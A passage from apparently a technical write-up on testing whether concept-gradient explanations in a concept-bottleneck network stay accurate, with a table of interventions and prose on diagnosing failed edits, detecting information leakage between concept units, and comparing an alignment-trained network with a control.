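| Remove random groups of 2, 5 and 10 active concepts | The scores also describe concepts acting together | The scores support claims about single removals only |
| Insert concepts that are absent | The gain extends to concepts outside the mask | Explanations should leave out absent concepts or measure their effects directly |
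| Replace 0 with 0.5, or with values from real photographs without the concept | The gain does not depend on one definition of "absent" | The network has learned the answer to one particular intervention |
| Compare the sizes of effects as well as their order | Users can read the scores as amounts | Users can at most rank concepts within one input |
| Edit the photograph or text itself | The scores predict responses to real changes in the concept | The gain is confined to the concept layer, or the units do not match their names |

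The tester should compare each group removal with removals of random groups that change the concept values by a similar amount. For every edit inside the network, the tester should also count the hidden units that leave the range they cover on real inputs. If the gain appears only when many units leave that range, the aligned gradients may reflect behaviour that never occurs in use.

A failure on edited inputs can have several causes, which can be distinguished by recording all the concept values before and after the edit. Suppose someone recolours a bird's yellow belly and the margin falls by 1.2, while the gradient for "yellow belly" predicts a fall of 0.4. If the "yellow belly" unit hardly changed, the concept predictor did not detect the edit. If that unit changed as expected and the others did not, the gradient is a poor guide to the head's response. If several other units also changed,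 either the edit altered more than the belly or information about the belly is spread across units labelled as other concepts.

A tester can check for leakage by swapping a unit's values between photographs that have the same label for that concept. If both photographs show birds with yellow bellies and the swap still changes the predicted species, the unit probably encodes more than whether the belly is yellow, although some of the difference may reflect how visible the belly is. If such changes became more common after alignment training, that would mean the loss had pushed extra information into the concepts.

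Finally, the tester should compare δ in the aligned network with δ in the control. If the effects are nearly the same and J has moved closer to them, training has made the gradients more accurate without much changing the behaviour they describe. If the effects themselves have changed, the new explanations may be right about the aligned network, but nobody should use them to explain the control or a model already in service. If J agrees better with δ on the trained intervention but does no better than the control's gradients on any of the five tests, training has improved only the agreement that the loss measures.
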